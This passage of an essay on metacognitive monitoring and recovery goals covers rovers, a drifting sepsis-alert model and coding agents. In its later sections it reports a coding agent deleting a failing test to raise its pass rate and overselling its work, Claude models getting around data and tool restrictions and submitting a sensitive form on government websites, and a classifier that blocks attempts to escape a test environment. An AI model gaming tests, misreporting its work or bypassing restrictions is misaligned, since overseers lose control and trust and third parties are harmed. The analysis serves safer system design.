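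Two other systems come closer to the original design. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner that writes down the expected result of each action and stops if the result doesn't appear. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it can revise its plan, run an experiment or correct its model of the glue. In *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a web agent records the expected effect of each step on a page and makes a new plan if the page changes in some other way.

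A monitor can raise many false alarms and still be useful. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, describes a system that turns written problems into equations and passes suspicious cases to a stronger language model. Only 48.8% of its warnings were correct, yet the whole system got 87.7% of problems right, because an unnecessary second opinion usually does little harm. IBM's SOFAI design also sends a problem to a slower solver when a metacognitive layer rejects the first answer, as Brodsky reports in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* But most such systems correct individual answers, and Shakarian found very little work on deciding how much effort to put into a problem or whether to continue with it.

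The simplest monitor would be the agent's own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but a user also needs to know which tasks failed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish failures from successes. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

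## When is recovery the wrong goal?

Anderson and Perlis aim to return a system to its expected level of performance. But some failures can't be undone, and others don't show up in any score. A system can also restore its score without doing its job, or bypass a limit that someone set on purpose.

### When the first failure is fatal

Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of failing on each drive, and one failure in ten destroys it. Its chance of surviving 1,000 drives is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A monitor that lets the rover recover from every non-fatal failure leaves this chance at 37%, while a design change that halves the fatal failures raises it to 61%. Comparing average gains and losses hides this difference, because a destroyed rover can't make up the loss on later drives.

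Safety engineers try to deal with such failures before a machine is in use. *MIL-STD-882E*, a US Department of Defense standard for military systems, ranks ways of reducing a hazard from most to least effective, as quoted by AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement. The best is to choose a design or material that removes the hazard, and the next is to change the design to reduce the risk. Automatic safety devices come third and warning devices fourth, ahead of procedures and training. A metacognitive loop would be a safety device or a warning device, so designers following the standard would rely on one only for hazards they couldn't remove or reduce through the design.

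The department's archived guide *System Safety* requires engineers to identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, check that the reductions worked, and document their acceptance of any remaining risk. This process runs from the start of a programme until the system's disposal. According to AcqNotes, hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence must go through the same process, so a developer can't skip the analysis because the system is expected to adapt.

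A list of hazards is no more complete than any other list, as Anderson and Perlis could object, but designers can start from the harm and work backwards. A rover can be lost for good in fairly few ways, such as falling, freezing or running out of power, and each suggests a limit. A ban on slopes steeper than 20 degrees covers cliffs, craters and ditches that nobody has mapped. Grouping failures by their effects, as Schmill and colleagues proposed for recovery, also helps with prevention.

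Self-monitoring can still help near such a limit if it is fast enough. A rover that needs three seconds to detect a drop and stop will travel 15 centimetres in that time at 5 centimetres per second, and 3 metres at 1 metre per second. At the higher speed, it has to detect the edge from at least 3 metres away or drive more slowly. The limits also have to apply while the rover is recovering from another problem, since trial and error, one of the loop's fallback responses, could take it over a cliff.

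### When nobody notices the loss

Anderson and colleagues specified that the loop had proved effective where a change reduced a system's *measured* performance. Many deployed systems receive no performance score, or receive one late.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their alert thresholds or their intended use. One system estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sent alerts to staff in the emergency department and on the wards. Its performance declined as follows:

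| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First six months of use | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The calibration slope shows whether the model exaggerates the differences between patients, and should be 1. With a slope of 0.69, if the model gives one patient ten times another's odds of sepsis, the real ratio is about 10^0.69, or 4.9.

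In the first six months, the model ranked patients almost as well as before, so its AUROC changed little, but its risk estimates were already wrong. An alert is triggered when the estimated risk crosses a fixed threshold, so wrong estimates may give staff too many alerts or too few.

Kopanitsa partly blames the delay in recording outcomes, which was 3 to 14 days for sepsis. But the decline lasted for months, so a hospital that recalculated the slope regularly could have detected it despite the delay. The alerts can also change the outcomes, which is a harder problem. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the record shows no sepsis, and the useful alert counts as a false alarm.

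A better reply is to monitor signals that don't depend on outcomes. In the sepsis system, more inputs went missing over time, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The falling calibration slope was much more strongly associated with the share of missing inputs (standardised coefficient −0.38) than with changes in the patients' demographics (−0.04). Two things that drift over time can be correlated without either causing the other, and all four systems came from one organisation. But Kopanitsa's combined analysis allowed for time, and the warning signals tended to change before the calibration or along with it.

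A change in record-keeping can also cause a sudden drop in performance. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tested a neural network that predicted heart failure and stroke, trained on patients up to the end of 2013. Its AUROC fell gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015, when the records switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of an international system of diagnosis codes. The patients were much the same as before. MYCIN at least returned "unrecognized response" when it received an unfamiliar name, whereas a network like this continues to produce risk estimates.

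The recorded rates of some important diseases also changed suddenly at the switch, so a monitor that tracked those rates could have raised an alarm before any outcome data arrived. The repair may also be simple. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that developers can sometimes restore a model by correcting technical errors that a revised data standard introduced.

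Silent decline isn't inevitable. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined predictions of acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals, and found no significant change in AUROC from year to year. Calibration sometimes shifted, but the study found no deterioration in the models' value for clinical decisions. A monitor that flagged every calibration shift for retraining would therefore have raised false alarms. Alerts became more frequent at one hospital but not at the other, so each hospital probably needs its own expectations.

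### When the score recovers but the work doesn't

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of software tests. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it and then reported that it had converted the tests, listing 16 in that file. If the deleted test was the only other one in the file, the pass rate rose from 94% to 100%, although the software was no better and had one fewer check.

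Deleting the test counts as a recovery under Anderson and Perlis's definition if the measure is the pass rate. A metacognitive loop could delete the test without malfunctioning. Suppose repairing the code takes 50 units of effort and works 80% of the time, while deleting the test takes 1 unit and always works. The ratio of effort to probability of success is 62.5 for the repair and 1 for the deletion, so a loop that tries the response with the lowest ratio first will always delete the test.

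Zhang used a language model to look for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences. Zhang found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. These rates don't measure how often agents restore a score in the wrong way, since an agent can also oversell work that has no score. But they show that an agent's own report of success isn't enough to establish that it has recovered.

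The best protection is a measure that the system can't change. For example, if the pass rate is the number of passing tests divided by the number of tests that existed before the agent started, a 94% pass rate stays at 94% when the agent deletes a failing test.

Even a fixed measure can miss part of the purpose. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, for example, so someone has to check a sample of the finished work in another way. If 2% of jobs have a serious hidden fault, an inspector who reliably recognises such faults has a 64% chance of finding at least one in 50 random jobs, and a 95% chance in 150. Inspection takes time, but the inspector doesn't have to predict how the agent might raise its score.

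### When the obstacle is there on purpose

The Grand Challenge vehicle that got stuck at a fence should have backed up and looked for another way round. On a farm, the same fence might mark land the vehicle isn't allowed to enter. The vehicle stops in both cases, so a monitor that checks only its progress will report the same anomaly. To tell the cases apart, the system needs information about who put up the fence and why. This weakens Anderson and colleagues' case for monitoring the system rather than the world, because that information is about other people.

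Language-model agents encounter many such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models got around restrictions on data or on their own tools. In others, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier, but in these cases the agent still continued with a task when it should have stopped.

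Anderson and colleagues advise a system to enter a safe state and call for help when it *cannot address* a problem. A capable agent often can address the problem by finding a way past the restriction, so the more capable the agent, the less often their condition for stopping applies. The rule therefore has to depend on what the agent has permission to do. If every way forward requires something outside that permission, the agent should stop, even if one of them would work.

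Tests of recovery can encourage agents to bypass restrictions they should respect. Kaynar and colleagues counted it as a success when an agent changed the permissions on a file and finished its task. This was reasonable in their experiment because the locked file was a fault they had created. But if developers train agents on many such tasks, and every lock is a fault, the training will reward agents for opening locks. A better set of tasks would include deliberate locks and give agents credit for leaving them alone.

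An agent might get past a restriction because it mistakes the restriction for a fault, or it might identify the restriction correctly and continue anyway. Clearer labels would help only with the first problem, so the second requires a safeguard outside the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. This is close to the safe state and call for help that Anderson and colleagues recommended, except that the agent doesn't decide when to stop. Anthropic also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

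Stopping to ask a person about every blocked request can make an agent much less useful. Suppose nine blocked requests in ten are due to ordinary faults and one is due to a deliberate restriction, and asking about each takes five minutes. Asking about all ten is then worthwhile only if getting past the restriction would do more harm than losing 50 minutes of work. For a mistyped file name in the user's own folder, it probably wouldn't. But this comparison assumes that the same person would lose the time and suffer the harm. If the restriction belongs to somebody else, the user gets the finished task while the other party is harmed, and the time the user saves doesn't justify that harm.

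### What should a recovery goal specify?

"Return quickly to the expected level of performance" leaves too much open for cases like these. A fuller goal would be: after a perturbation, the system returns a named measure to a stated level within a stated time, without breaking certain fixed limits on the way, and if it can't, it stops in a safe state and alerts somebody who can help. Here is how a designer might fill in the details for three systems, with invented figures:

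| | Rover | Sepsis model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | 100 metres a day towards the target | Calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 | 95% of the original tests pass |
| **Fixed limits** | No slopes above 20 degrees, and enough power for the night | No new alert threshold without a doctor's approval | No deleted tests or changed permissions |
| **Time allowed** | Three days | Two months | One hour |
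| **When to stop** | After three failed attempts, or if the battery falls below 40% | If missing inputs double | After three failed repairs, or if the next step needs new permission |
| **Safe state** | Park and contact Earth | Turn off the alerts and tell staff | Leave the old code in use and ask the user |

The time allowed for recovery depends on how fast harm builds up and how long it takes to measure performance. A one-week deadline would make little sense for the sepsis model, because some outcomes take two weeks to reach the records. The hospital needs a quicker signal, such as missing inputs, to decide when to stop using the model. It can use the calibration slope later to check whether a repair worked.

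A deadline can also conflict with a limit. If the only gentle route takes the rover five days, it can't meet a three-day deadline without crossing steep ground. The limit has to take priority, and the rover should stop or request more time. Otherwise, a tight enough deadline would justify breaking any limit.

Choosing a safe state takes as much thought as planning the recovery. Turning off the sepsis alerts is safe only if staff still look for sepsis themselves, which they may do less carefully after relying on the model for a year.

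Writing down the limits brings back the problem of incomplete lists. If designers list only forbidden actions, the agent may do anything they forgot, whereas with a list of permitted actions it stops and asks, which is usually a less harmful mistake. But a short list of permitted actions would rule out some of the most useful recoveries, such as breaking the rubber tap in Polycraft. It makes sense to let a system improvise where somebody can undo the results and nobody else is harmed, and to require permission for everything else.
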